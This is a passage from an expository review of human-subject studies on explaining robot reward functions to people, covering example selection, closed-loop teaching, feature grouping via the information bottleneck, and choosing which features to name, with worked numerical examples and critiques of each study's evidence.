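| Based on beliefs | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Choosing examples based on people's likely beliefs made no significant difference overall. It raised scores on hard tests from 37 to 44 percent and lowered them on easy tests from 90 to 83 percent. People also reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few examples were too surprising to absorb.

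Gradual introduction also had no significant effect overall, and the researchers suggest that three features may be too few for it to help. It may have a narrower benefit, though. In the table, nearly all of the loss on easy tests came from the group that saw surprising examples about every feature at once, and the group that met the features gradually avoided it. The method is worth testing with ten features, because there would be far more to hold back at the start.

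Other methods choose examples without regard to the weights. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) scores each situation by the difference between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, and builds a summary from clips around the highest-scoring situations. People who saw these summaries of agents playing a version of Pacman were better at choosing the stronger agent than people who saw random clips or the start of a game. A variant that avoids similar clips helped further.

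This kind of summary suits someone who wants to know whether an agent copes in a crisis, but it can leave out parts of a long reward function. If the delivery robot had a penalty of 100 for using stairs, situations near stairs would have the largest differences and could fill the whole summary, so the viewer wouldn't learn how the robot treats mud. The variant reduces this risk, but the number of clips is fixed, so adding features still leaves fewer clips for each.

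In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, Huang, Held and colleagues start from the fact that people don't infer weights exactly. An exact reasoner permanently rules out a set of weights after one conflicting example, while a person may miss the conflict or only start to doubt those weights. Modeling these imperfect inferences can lead to better examples, but the researchers found that showing a variety of behavior (coverage) matters too.

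### Testing people while they learn

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds tests to the demonstrations to find out which examples a person has misunderstood. The program keeps a large sample of weights the person might believe are correct. After each demonstration or answer, weights that fit it stay as likely as before, and others become less likely the further they are from fitting. Unlike exact elimination, this lets the program revise its estimate of the person's beliefs when they fail a question about something it had already taught.

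Each lesson covers a small piece of the reward function, such as the upper and lower bounds on the penalty for mud, and ends with a test. If the person gets it wrong, the program shows the correct route, gives a simpler demonstration on the same point and tests them again until they succeed.

A study of 204 people compared this full version with two others. One group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance. Another also took a test after each lesson, and those who got it wrong saw the correct answer but got no further teaching. Every group had a median of 11 demonstrations and tests in the delivery world and 22 in a harder world with a skateboard. Both worlds had three features, so the number of features alone didn't determine how many examples people received.

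Full teaching reduced average regret on later tests by 43 percent, from 0.42 with demonstrations alone to 0.24. The middle group averaged 0.29, which wasn't significantly different from either. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard world, where full teaching cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33.

This improvement was in how bad people's mistakes were. When Lee counted only whether each route was the best possible, he found no significant differences between the groups. The full teaching also didn't make people feel that they understood the agent better.

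Lee also asked participants to guess the weights at the end. In each world, just over half got the signs right, even though most had learned to draw reasonable routes. He suspects that some people imitate the routes they have seen instead of inferring weights. Imitators don't have to learn any ratios, but they do have to recognize which earlier map a new one resembles. If each feature is either present or absent, three features allow eight kinds of map and ten allow 1,024, so imitation would work poorly for a reward function with many features.

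### Weights, teaching or both

Lee tested whether demonstrations still help people who can read the weights instead of inferring them. The study compared three groups of 68 people. One saw the weights as numbers and bars, one received the full teaching, and one received both. The people who saw the weights had them on every page, including the tests, so they didn't have to remember them. The journal version is *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025).

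The table gives the average regret in these groups and the two others from the closed-loop study. With Lee's scaled weights, one action is worth 0.21 points in the delivery world and 0.72 in the skateboard world. Dividing the regret by these amounts gives the equivalent number of wasted actions.

| What people received | Delivery: regret | In actions | Skateboard: regret | In actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
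| Weights only | 0.254 | 1.2 | 1.070 | 1.5 |
| Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.210 | 1.0 | 0.624 | 0.9 |
| Demonstrations, tests and correct answers | 0.162 | 0.8 | 0.412 | 0.6 |
| Full teaching | 0.160 | 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.5 |
| Full teaching and weights | 0.118 | 0.6 | 0.320 | 0.4 |

People who saw only the weights did worst in both worlds. Their regret averaged 0.66 across the two, compared with 0.24 for full teaching and 0.22 for the combination. Both differences were highly significant (p < 0.001), while the difference between full teaching and the combination was not. In the delivery world alone, full teaching's lead over the weights was only suggestive (p = 0.08).

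The difficulty of planning probably explains this result, since a list of three weights is too short to be hard to read. In the skateboard world, the agent loses 1 point per action but gains 0.825 for moving with the skateboard, so it loses only 0.175 per square when riding. Suppose the goal is five squares away. If the skateboard is three squares from the start and six from the goal, the agent loses 3 + 6 × 0.175 = 4.05 points by fetching it, compared with 5 by walking. If the skateboard is one square further from both, the agent loses 5.225 points by fetching it and should walk. To work this out from the weights, a person has to think of fetching the skateboard, count the squares in both parts of that route and multiply the second count by 0.175.

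The group with weights went straight from the list to the tests, so it also had no practice. The combined group had the same weights plus demonstrations, tests and feedback, so its advantage could come from any of these. Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since people who only watched demonstrations also had lower regret than people who only saw weights. But the demonstration-only group took part in a different experiment, and Lee reports no statistical test of that comparison. Testing a group that saw the weights and practiced with feedback, but watched no demonstrations, would separate the effect of practice from that of demonstrations.

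The averages for full teaching are the same in both experiments, which suggests that Lee reused the earlier group instead of recruiting a new one. If so, the comparison between weights and teaching also compares people recruited at different times.

People who saw only the weights made the worst predictions, but they rated their understanding higher than people who had only the teaching, averaging 4.21 compared with 3.65 on a five-point scale. They also found their explanation easier to use. Participants gave these ratings before the tests, so they had not yet seen that they would struggle.

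The result seems to contradict Sanneman and Shah's 2022 experiment, in which direct information did best. Lee notes that their experiment compared it with HIGHLIGHTS-type summaries, which don't adapt to the viewer, while his compared it with a full course of teaching. The experiments also used different tasks and tests. The results could both be right, because a list of weights may work better than a few dramatic clips but worse than a well-planned lesson.

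Lee expects weights alone to become less adequate as a domain gets more complex, and counts the number of features as one kind of complexity. His evidence comes from two worlds that differ in size, in how much planning they need and in how close the best routes are to one another. Both have three features, so the evidence doesn't show the effect of adding more. Extra features would make a list of weights harder to use, but they would also make the teaching longer, and no study has measured which effect is larger.

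The extra difficulty of the skateboard world also depends on the unit. Every group had higher average regret there, but only the people given just the weights wasted more actions. Lee reports that dividing regret by the reward of the best route left his significant findings unchanged, and people rated the skateboard world as harder to understand. Researchers who compare reward functions of different lengths will face the same choice of units, because every new weight changes the scale.

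### Contrasting the plan with its alternatives

An explanation can show people what else a robot could have done, so they don't have to imagine it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that crosses a building while trying to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. For each goal, the paper's program looks for another plan that would do better on it. The robot then explains what that plan would gain and lose, and that the gain isn't worth the loss.

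The analysis included answers from 99 people. Each participant received a set of costs, such as $1 per second of travel, and had to decide whether a robot's plan was the best available for someone with those costs. Everyone saw the plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three contrasting plans.

The contrasting plans multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Odds can make an effect look larger than it is, so it helps to convert them. For a typical person and question, the fitted model gives these chances of being right:

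| Robot's plan | Without contrasting plans | With contrasting plans |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the given costs | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

Without the contrasts, people were more likely than not to approve a plan that didn't suit them. They were also just as confident about these plans as about the good ones.

This study shows that people judge a plan better when they can see the best alternatives to it. Lee and colleagues (2022) cite it as a sign that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward function, but that claim is broader than the study supports. The costs that participants saw described their own preferences, not the robot's weights, and no group had to learn the robot's reward function from the costs or from demonstrations.

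The explanation would grow quickly with more features. With three goals, it contains at most three alternatives, each compared on up to three values, for a total of nine comparisons. With ten goals, there could be a hundred. A designer could include only the two or three most competitive alternatives, but the reader might then miss a trade-off they care about.

### Letting people ask for examples

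People can also request the examples they need. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let participants set up a situation on the screen and see what the robot would do. They compared this with examples chosen by a program and with a mixture of both, and never showed participants the weights.

Each of the study's 24 participants learned about three simulated robots, using a different method for each. With the mixture, people correctly predicted 90 percent of a recycling robot's actions, compared with 68 percent when the program chose every example. However, each of these groups had only eight people, and the method had no significant effect on predictions across the three robots (p = 0.17). Three quarters of the participants said they wanted both kinds of example and control over the balance between them.

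Many people found the robot with the fewest possible situations (400) the hardest to understand, while many found the recycling robot intuitive even though it had about 80,000. Qian and Unhelkar think familiarity explains the difference, since the harder robot did unexpected things such as driving backward. A short reward function may likewise be hard to learn if it produces behavior people don't expect.

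The program chooses its own examples based on a set of beliefs a person might hold about the robot. Qian and Unhelkar generate these beliefs by shuffling the true weights among the features. Four different weights can be arranged in 24 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. A program teaching a long reward function would therefore have to work from a small sample of the possible misunderstandings, which might not include the one the person has.

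### Judging whether an update helped

When a robot learns from corrections, the person teaching it has to decide whether each change was an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates*, with 280 people and a grid world with five features. Participants knew the target weights: +4, +2 and −2 for collecting balls of three colors, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. They corrected an agent's moves, and the program offered a new policy that fitted the corrections.

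Most groups watched the old and new policies side by side before choosing one. Some people saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The choice of board mattered most when the new policy was worse. In these cases, 72.7 percent of the choices made by people who saw the board with the largest difference were correct, judged by the policies' average scores over 18 boards. For people who saw the board they had corrected, the figure was only 42.0 percent, which is below chance. They had seen the agent improve on that board but could not see that it did worse on others.

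In a direct comparison, people only have to decide which of two runs they prefer, without inferring the weights. That could make it attractive for long reward functions, although Solomon and colleagues used five features throughout. Revealing changes in several features would still take several boards. The program also used the true weights to find the most revealing board, and a robot that is still learning what someone wants doesn't have them. It could instead look for boards where the two policies behave differently, but some of those differences might not matter to the person.

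### Rewards without named features

The inference from half-spaces assumes that the observer knows which features to look for. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, by Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert, proposes using examples to explain reward functions that a neural network has learned, which may have no such list of features. Their program takes a short piece of the agent's run, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and shows the average reward of each. If a car scores +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving toward the next lane, a viewer might guess that the network penalizes swerving.

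Showing the rewards tells the viewer more than an ordinary demonstration does, because the viewer can see the size of the difference in reward as well as its direction. But the viewer has to guess what caused it. The car that swerved also came closer to the other lane and may have traveled further, and the viewer can't tell from one pair of runs which of these explains the difference.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a second neural network instead of on people. The reward function came from a simulated rescue in a burning building. The network received 46 hand-defined features, such as the average distance from an object, and trained on 800 pairs of runs. Its predictions for new runs correlated with the true rewards at 0.60 at most. People might spot a pattern from fewer examples, but they would have to find the features themselves, and they are unlikely to look through 800 pairs.

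## Grouping features into fewer, broader ones

Lists of weights and sets of example routes get longer as a reward function gains features. A designer can keep an explanation short by merging features into one item, such as "bad ground" for mud, gravel, puddles and ice. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* found that hand-made groupings like this ranked second to direct display for understanding and were associated with lower workload when there were many features. But merging features hides the differences between them, so someone has to decide which differences the reader can do without.

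### Grouping by hand

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* describes two ways to group features. A designer can merge the reward function's existing features, or choose broader concepts in advance and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the original rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot's penalty is 3 for a patch of mud and 1 for a patch of gravel, and the concept "bad ground" covers both. If the robot meets equal numbers of each, the best-fitting penalty for bad ground is 2. If three quarters of the patches are mud, it is 2.5. The penalty for bad ground therefore varies between sites, even though the robot's penalties for mud and gravel stay the same. A reader who sees a penalty of 2.5 will expect the robot to take a two-action detour around any patch of bad ground, but it does so only for mud and drives straight over gravel.

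A group can also give people a new concept to learn. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, a newly defined concept added about as much time as six extra lines, so by that measure a group would save time only if it shortened the explanation by more than six lines. Removing fewer lines might be enough in a reward function, where every line involves arithmetic.

An earlier version of that work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), compared rules that used named, separately defined concepts with rules that wrote out the same conditions in full. When the conditions were written out, people answered about 15 seconds faster in one set of questions and 12 in the other, and they were more satisfied. Accuracy hardly changed. A name that people already understand, like "bad ground", should take less effort than one they have to look up.

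### The information bottleneck

Sanneman and colleagues had a program do the grouping. They used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published in 1999. Here X is the item that needs explaining, such as a square on a map, Y is its reward, and Z is the group the program puts it in. The program looks for the grouping with the highest value of

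I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing narrows down another. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. I(Y;Z), the grouping's informativeness, is how much knowing the group narrows down the reward. I(X;Z), its complexity, is how much knowing the group narrows down the square. In the same sense, "crimson" is a more complex label than "red" because it picks out a smaller range of colors. β is the penalty for each bit of complexity, so a high β favors fewer, broader groups.

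Take a grid of eight squares with these rewards:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | +1 | +1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Bottom row | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |

A coarse explanation could treat each row as a group and show its average reward, +0.8 for the top and −0.8 for the bottom. A finer one could use four groups, one for each pair of equal squares. Both show that the top row is better, but only the finer one shows that the left half of each row is better than the right.

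Reward distortion measures a grouping's error as the average squared difference between each square's true reward and its group's average reward, which is the best guess from the group alone. With one group per row, every guess is off by 0.2, so the distortion is 0.04.

| Grouping | Groups | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
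| Top and bottom rows | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Left and right halves | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Four equal pairs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Every square separate | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Splitting the four pairs into eight single squares adds one bit of complexity but no information about the reward. If β is 0.5, the four pairs score 2 − 1 = 1, while the eight squares score 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

The two halves are as informative as the two rows, but their distortion is 16 times as high. Mutual information depends on how many rewards are still possible, not on how far apart they are. A square in the top row could be worth +1 or +0.6, and a square in the left half could be worth +1 or −0.6, so one bit of uncertainty remains in both cases. In their preprint, Sanneman and colleagues say they judge explanations by distortion because mutual information doesn't reflect the size of errors.

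β also gives a designer little control over the number of groups in this example. Any value between 0 and 1 favors the four pairs, and any value above 1 favors a single group. A designer who wants two groups would do better to fix the complexity at one bit and pick the grouping with the least distortion.

### Heat maps of a grid

In the first of their two experiments, Sanneman and colleagues showed each participant the rewards of two five-by-five grids, using heat maps that gave every square in a group the same color. In the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth +1 and the rewards fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, to a minimum of −1. In the other grid, the rewards were random numbers between −1 and +1.

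Good groupings usually become more accurate as they become more detailed, which makes it hard to separate the effects of accuracy and detail. The researchers therefore added deliberately poor groupings by having the program group the squares by row or column instead of by reward. Grouping by column divides the map into vertical strips, which can be as detailed as a good grouping but describe the rewards much less accurately. Three kinds of grouping and five levels of detail, from one region to eight, gave 15 possible explanations for each grid.

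Fifty-one people completed the survey and 45 remained in the analysis, so only about three people saw each explanation of each grid. They ranked features by importance, drew the best route and rated their workload. The table gives rank correlations for this experiment and for the color experiment described below.

| Rewards | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
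|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colors, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colors, scrambled | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

In both grids, people did worse on both tests when the groups represented the rewards less accurately. But the very strong correlations for feature ranking partly follow from the test's design. The heat map stayed on the screen, so people could copy the order from it. Someone who perfectly copies a map with only one color ranks everything as equal and misses every true difference. A correlation of −0.97 is therefore good evidence that people read the heat maps consistently, but weaker evidence that they understood the reward function well enough to use that understanding elsewhere.

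The route scores are stronger evidence on that point because people had to plan with the values they saw. The correlations for route scores were weaker but still substantial.

### Values on a separate chart

The second experiment used 122 colors. People collected colored samples on a grid, and each sample's reward depended on the amount of blue in its color. In the smooth version, the reward was that amount, from 0 to 1. In the scrambled version, the researchers cut the range into eight bands and gave neighboring bands very different rewards, so a blue value of 0.124 earned 0.5 while 0.126 earned −0.5.

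The deliberately poor groupings sorted colors by how much red they contained. One had two groups with average blue values of 0.43 and 0.47, from which a reader would have learned almost nothing about the reward.

Forty-seven people completed this survey, and 45 remained in the analysis. Less distorted explanations again went with better rankings, but not reliably with better routes. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses and the separate chart, and add that similar colors may have been hard to tell apart. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them. Showing the same rewards on the chart to some participants and on the task grid to others would directly test the chart's effect.

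### How much detail costs

Sanneman and colleagues then combined the two reward functions in each experiment and fitted mixed-effects regression models with a separate baseline for each participant. In these equations, D is distortion and C is complexity in bits.

| Measure | Grid | Colors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking | 0.35 − 0.92D | 0.34 − 0.70D |
| Best demonstration | 1.02 − 2.19D | 0.73 − 1.11D (not significant) |
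| Workload | 79.8 + 33.5C | 156.2 + 39.4C |

All the other trends were significant, including the effect of complexity on workload in both experiments. In the grid, raising the distortion from 0 to 0.1 lowers the predicted best-demonstration score from about 1 to 0.8. Going from one region to four equal ones (two bits) raises the predicted workload from 80 to 147.

Even with no distortion, the predicted ranking score is only about 0.35 out of 1. This may be partly because the ranking question ignores signs, and people could easily rank a square worth −1 below one worth +0.5 by mistake.

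The workload equations also suggest that where people see the values affects workload. A color chart with a single group, which contains no useful detail, has a predicted workload of 156, compared with 147 for a grid with four groups. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed, but designers may reduce workload more by moving the values off a separate chart than by cutting the number of groups.

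Sanneman and colleagues suggest using results like these to set the level of detail. The designer chooses an acceptable workload, calculates how much complexity it allows, and then minimizes distortion at that level of complexity. According to the equation for the grid task, a workload limit of 130 would allow 1.5 bits, or slightly fewer than three equal groups. In the color task, the same limit would allow no detail, because the predicted workload starts at 156. The method therefore needs new measurements for each task and display.

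Workload probably doesn't rise linearly with detail at every level. The researchers suspect that removing too much detail can raise the workload, because a vague explanation takes more effort to interpret. They also warn that the engineers who choose the level of detail may prefer demanding explanations that other people then have to use.

A similar trade-off appears outside robotics. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compares charts that explain machine-learning models and finds that more accurate charts can demand more mental effort. The paper's own design aims to keep much of the accuracy of the most detailed charts while demanding less effort. This is possible when some of the detail adds little. For example, in one of the more detailed color groupings, two groups had average rewards of 0.17 and 0.18, so merging them would have lost almost nothing.

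Sanneman and colleagues also found weak evidence that smooth reward functions are easier to group than irregular ones. Distortion correlated more strongly with ranking for the smooth functions. But in the grids, distortion correlated slightly more strongly with route scores for the random rewards, and a stronger correlation doesn't mean that people understood the reward function better.

### More groups or more features

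The number of regions in these experiments ranged from one to eight, but the grid always had 25 squares and the chart always had 122 colors. The experiments therefore tested more detailed displays of the same reward function rather than longer reward functions, so they can't show whether people understand four groups made from forty features as well as four groups made from eight. The larger groups would probably hide more, since each would have about ten features instead of two.

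Squares are also easier to group than named features. A reader can see which squares belong to a region, so the group needs no name, and each square counts once when a route crosses it. With a named feature like "bad ground", the reader has to know what the phrase covers, count the patches and multiply.

The program also needs the reward of every item before it can group them, and Sanneman and colleagues assumed that the true rewards were available. A robot that is still learning can supply the rewards it has learned so far, which is enough to explain its current estimates. But it doesn't have the rewards its teacher intends, so it can't check whether a group merges items the teacher wants to keep apart. The exact calculation also gets much slower as the number of squares grows, although faster approximate methods exist.

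### Errors hidden inside a group

A teacher uses an explanation to find what the robot has learned wrongly, but grouping features can hide those errors. Suppose the teacher wants a penalty of 5 for mud and 1 for gravel, but the robot has learned 1 for mud and 5 for gravel. If the explanation combines the two into "bad ground", the intended and learned penalties both add up to 6, and both average 3.

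With a penalty of 1 for each action, a robot with the intended reward function takes a four-action detour around mud and drives straight over gravel. With the actual reward function, it takes a four-action detour around gravel and drives straight through mud. The teacher sees the number they expected and has no reason to correct it.

When one number replaces the weights of m features, those weights can change in m − 1 independent ways without changing the display. With ten features in three groups, there are seven such ways. Errors that move all the weights in a group in the same direction remain visible. If the robot had learned 2.5 for mud and 0.5 for gravel, the sum would be 3, and the teacher would know something was wrong.

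Robots are especially likely to make the errors that a sensible-looking group hides, because designers tend to group related features, which often occur together. If every muddy stretch in the teacher's demonstrations has an equal amount of gravel, the robot can learn only the sum of the two penalties from them. Penalties of 5 and 1 fit the demonstrations as well as 1 and 5. A robot that learns the wrong split does no harm while mud and gravel keep appearing together, but it will misjudge a path that has only one of them.

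### Choosing groups that hide less

One remedy is to group features by their learned weights, as the information bottleneck does with rewards, and to limit how much the weights in a group can differ. If every weight is within 0.5 of the value shown for its group, the reader knows each weight to within 0.5. Mud and gravel with learned penalties of 1 and 5 would then go into separate groups, and the teacher would see the swap.

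This also works when the robot wrongly treats two features alike. Suppose it has learned a penalty of 3 for both mud and gravel. If the display reads "mud and gravel: 3 each", the teacher can see that both penalties are wrong, while "bad ground: 6" would still look right. But features with similar weights may have nothing else in common. A group that contains gravel, noise and closed doors is accurate but hard to name or remember, so the designer has to choose between meaningful and precise groups.

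A designer who prefers groups based on meaning can add a little information to each one:

| Learned penalties (mud, gravel) | Sum | Sum with range | Sum with largest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 (as intended) | 6 | 6 (1 to 5) | 6, mostly mud |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 6 (1 to 5) | 6, mostly gravel |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 (3 to 3) | 6, shared equally |

The range reveals the equal weights but not the swap. Naming the feature with the largest weight reveals both and takes only a few words. This would work less well in a group of ten, where the other nine weights could still be in any order.

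### Opening a group when it matters

A robot could also start with broad groups and give details only when someone needs them. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) tested this in *Are We On The Same Page?* with a simulated robot that guides a person out of an office building after an earthquake. The robot can first explain that the power is out, then add that this has locked a door and stopped the elevator. It stops explaining once the person understands why it is acting this way. The researchers sorted ten possible changes to the building into five groups.

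Over ten scenarios, grouping gave an average of 4.3 explanations, compared with about nine for each of two methods without groups. Its accuracy was 94 percent, compared with 87 percent for a method that spread the details over the course of the plan and 78 percent for one that presented all the details in a helpful order. People also reported less mental demand with the grouped explanations.

The analysis used 54 of 68 responses and excluded people who took more than four minutes, who may have included those who struggled most. The robot also explained facts about a building, with no weights to compare. People can often guess the consequences of a power outage, but they can't work out the separate penalties for mud and gravel from their sum.

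Another weakness of opening groups on request, for teaching, is that people ask for details when something puzzles them, and a teacher who expects a total of 6 won't be puzzled to see it. The robot would have to open the group unasked, which it could do whenever its demonstrations fail to separate the group's members. It can check this without knowing the intended weights.

An explanation could also name the feature that decides each route. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, found that people often explain differences between plans in a similar way. They asked 20 people why a plan became worse or impossible under a new restriction, for example why a delivery takes longer in a truck without refrigeration. Of the 160 answers, 151 mentioned at least one detail of the problem that the researchers could remove to test whether it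 caused the difference. There were 265 such mentions, and in 60 percent of them, removing the detail made the difference disappear completely.

The same check would work on the swapped penalties. When the robot takes a four-action detour around gravel, a program can set the penalty for gravel to zero and plan again. The direct route becomes the best one, so the display can expand the "bad ground" group and show that gravel caused the detour. A teacher who considers gravel a minor nuisance would notice the mistake. The check can only reveal errors that affect a route the teacher sees, so it would miss the swap on maps with no gravel or mud.

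None of the studies described here asked teachers to find a mistake through a grouped explanation. An experiment could give teachers the intended weights, show them a robot that has swapped two of them, and compare three kinds of explanation. The first would give only each group's total, the second would also name the group's largest feature, and the third would expand a group when one of its features decides a route. Varying the number of features in each group would show how quickly teachers start to miss errors as groups grow.

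## Naming only the features that need attention

An explanation can also stay short by showing only some of the features, with their exact weights. This avoids the loss of detail from grouping features and suits readers who can combine only a few items at once. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, such subsets did worse than direct display and abstraction, but tests of overall understanding also cover the features a subset omits. They are therefore a strict test of an explanation meant to help with one decision or correction, since its usefulness depends mostly on which features it shows.

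### Eight features and a close decision

Suppose the delivery robot's reward function has five more features, all with small penalties, and the robot has to choose between two routes. The table shows how many points each feature adds to or takes from each route.

| Feature | Weight | Left route | Right route | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | +3.5 | +3.5 | +3.5 | 0 |
| Mud | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
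| Actions | −1 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Occupied offices | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Closed doors | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ramps | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Puddles | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Carpets | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Total | | −10.8 | −10.5 | +0.3 |

The three largest weights account for more than 90 percent of the points gained and lost on either route, but a reader who sees only those three will conclude that the routes tie. Choosing the features that contribute most to each route's total gives the same three. The robot goes right because of the fourth feature, the penalty for passing an occupied office. Without that penalty, the left route would score 0.6 points higher than the right.

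A designer explaining this choice should therefore pick features by how much they differ between the routes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for this, called a minimum sufficient explanation. According to *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method subtracts one action's predicted rewards from the other's, component by component, and looks for the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Here the right route's disadvantages are the door and the puddle, which add up to 0.7 points. Avoiding the office is worth 0.9, so that one feature is enough. The method uses a similar rule to list the drawbacks.

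The explanation isn't always short. If an option has one drawback of 4 points and seven advantages of 0.6 points each, the explanation has to list all seven advantages, because six add up to only 3.6. It also covers only one decision, so learning about offices wouldn't help someone prepare for the one-patch map, where the same method would name mud.

### What the person seems to have missed

The features worth naming also depend on what the person already knows. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that tries to infer what a teammate knows from their behavior. It assumes the teammate plans sensibly but doesn't know part of the reward function. If one corner of a grid is worth 10 points and another 100, and the teammate heads for the 10, they probably don't know about the 100.

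The robot works out how someone would act if they knew only some of the reward components, and finds the set for which this predicted behavior best matches what the person has done. It then simulates telling them about each missing component in turn and picks the one that would raise their reward the most. It interrupts if the benefit outweighs the downside of interrupting.

Adding one component at a time can miss a problem. Suppose a person plans a direct route past two hazards they don't know about, each with a penalty of 1.5 points, and a detour around both would add two actions, with a total penalty of 2 points. Learning about either hazard alone wouldn't change their plan, because 1.5 is less than 2. The robot would therefore mention neither hazard, although a person who knew about both would take the detour and lose one point less.

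Tabrez and colleagues tested the method with 26 people, who each filled a board with colored blocks alongside a robot arm. As in Sudoku, the rules limited placement, and no color could appear twice in the same row or next to itself. The robot warned people when they were about to make the game unsolvable. In one group, it also named the rule that the move would eventually break.

Eight of the ten people who heard only a warning then made the game unsolvable, compared with two of the ten who also heard the reason. Even with groups this small, a difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02 on an exact test of these counts). The remaining six people made no mistakes and heard no warnings. People in the warning-only group wrote that they hadn't trusted a robot that gave no reason.

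Everyone had learned the rules before playing, so the robot was showing people how a known rule applied rather than teaching them one they didn't know. The result is good evidence that people are more likely to act on a correction that comes with a specific reason, but weaker evidence that the robot can identify which part of a reward function someone doesn't know, since it had only three components to choose from.

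Eight components give 256 possible sets of things a person might know, and each additional component doubles that number. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) reports a faster algorithm for related explanations that handles much larger problems. The original method also can't detect a feature that the person has imagined.

### What the robot is unsure of

Reward coaching assumes that the robot has the right reward function and the person doesn't. When a person teaches a robot, the roles are reversed. Merker and colleagues have the robot look through the demonstrations it was given for features the teacher may have neglected, name those features, and ask for new demonstrations.

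The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a teacher carries a cup past a laptop at 29, 30 and 31 centimeters, they are probably controlling that distance. If they pass a person at 15, 30 and 45 centimeters, they either don't care about that distance or weren't paying attention to it. Some features naturally vary more than others, so Merker and colleagues simulate teachers who do and don't attend to each feature, and compare the real variance with both. The robot then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the demonstrations.

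The number of possible sets again doubles with each added feature, so a language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about. In simulations with eight features, it removed the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The simulated robot then learned as fast as or faster than robots that asked about random features.

When it learns from the new demonstrations, the robot takes into account what the teacher was attending to. It assumes that the probability of a route τ is proportional to

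exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

where θ holds the reward weights and each β is the teacher's attention to one feature. If β is zero for the laptop, every possible laptop weight fits the demonstration equally well, so the robot learns nothing about the laptop from it. The robot sets β low for the neglected features in the first demonstrations. In the new ones it sets β high for the features it named and low for the rest.

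### The study with a real arm

Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. They all knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. Each person taught the robot in three conditions: it asked for a demonstration without guidance, first showed the route it would take, or named the feature it was unsure about. In each condition, people gave three demonstrations when the robot was unsure about distance to people and three when it was unsure about the laptop.

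The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward function improved. On their scale, 1 equals the full range of true rewards among the test routes.

| Request | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Robot shows its route | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 |

Only naming the feature led to an improvement. The difference from both alternatives was highly significant (p < 0.001), though small on this scale. However, the robot used the attention weighting only in the naming condition, because only naming gave it a basis for assuming what people were attending to. When Merker and colleagues removed the weighting, the change in the naming condition fell to −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When they applied it to all three conditions, naming still had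 the best result, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

The gain therefore came from the combination of naming the feature and weighting the demonstrations. The robot weighted the demonstrations because the feature had been named, but the study can't establish that naming it made the demonstrations themselves more useful.

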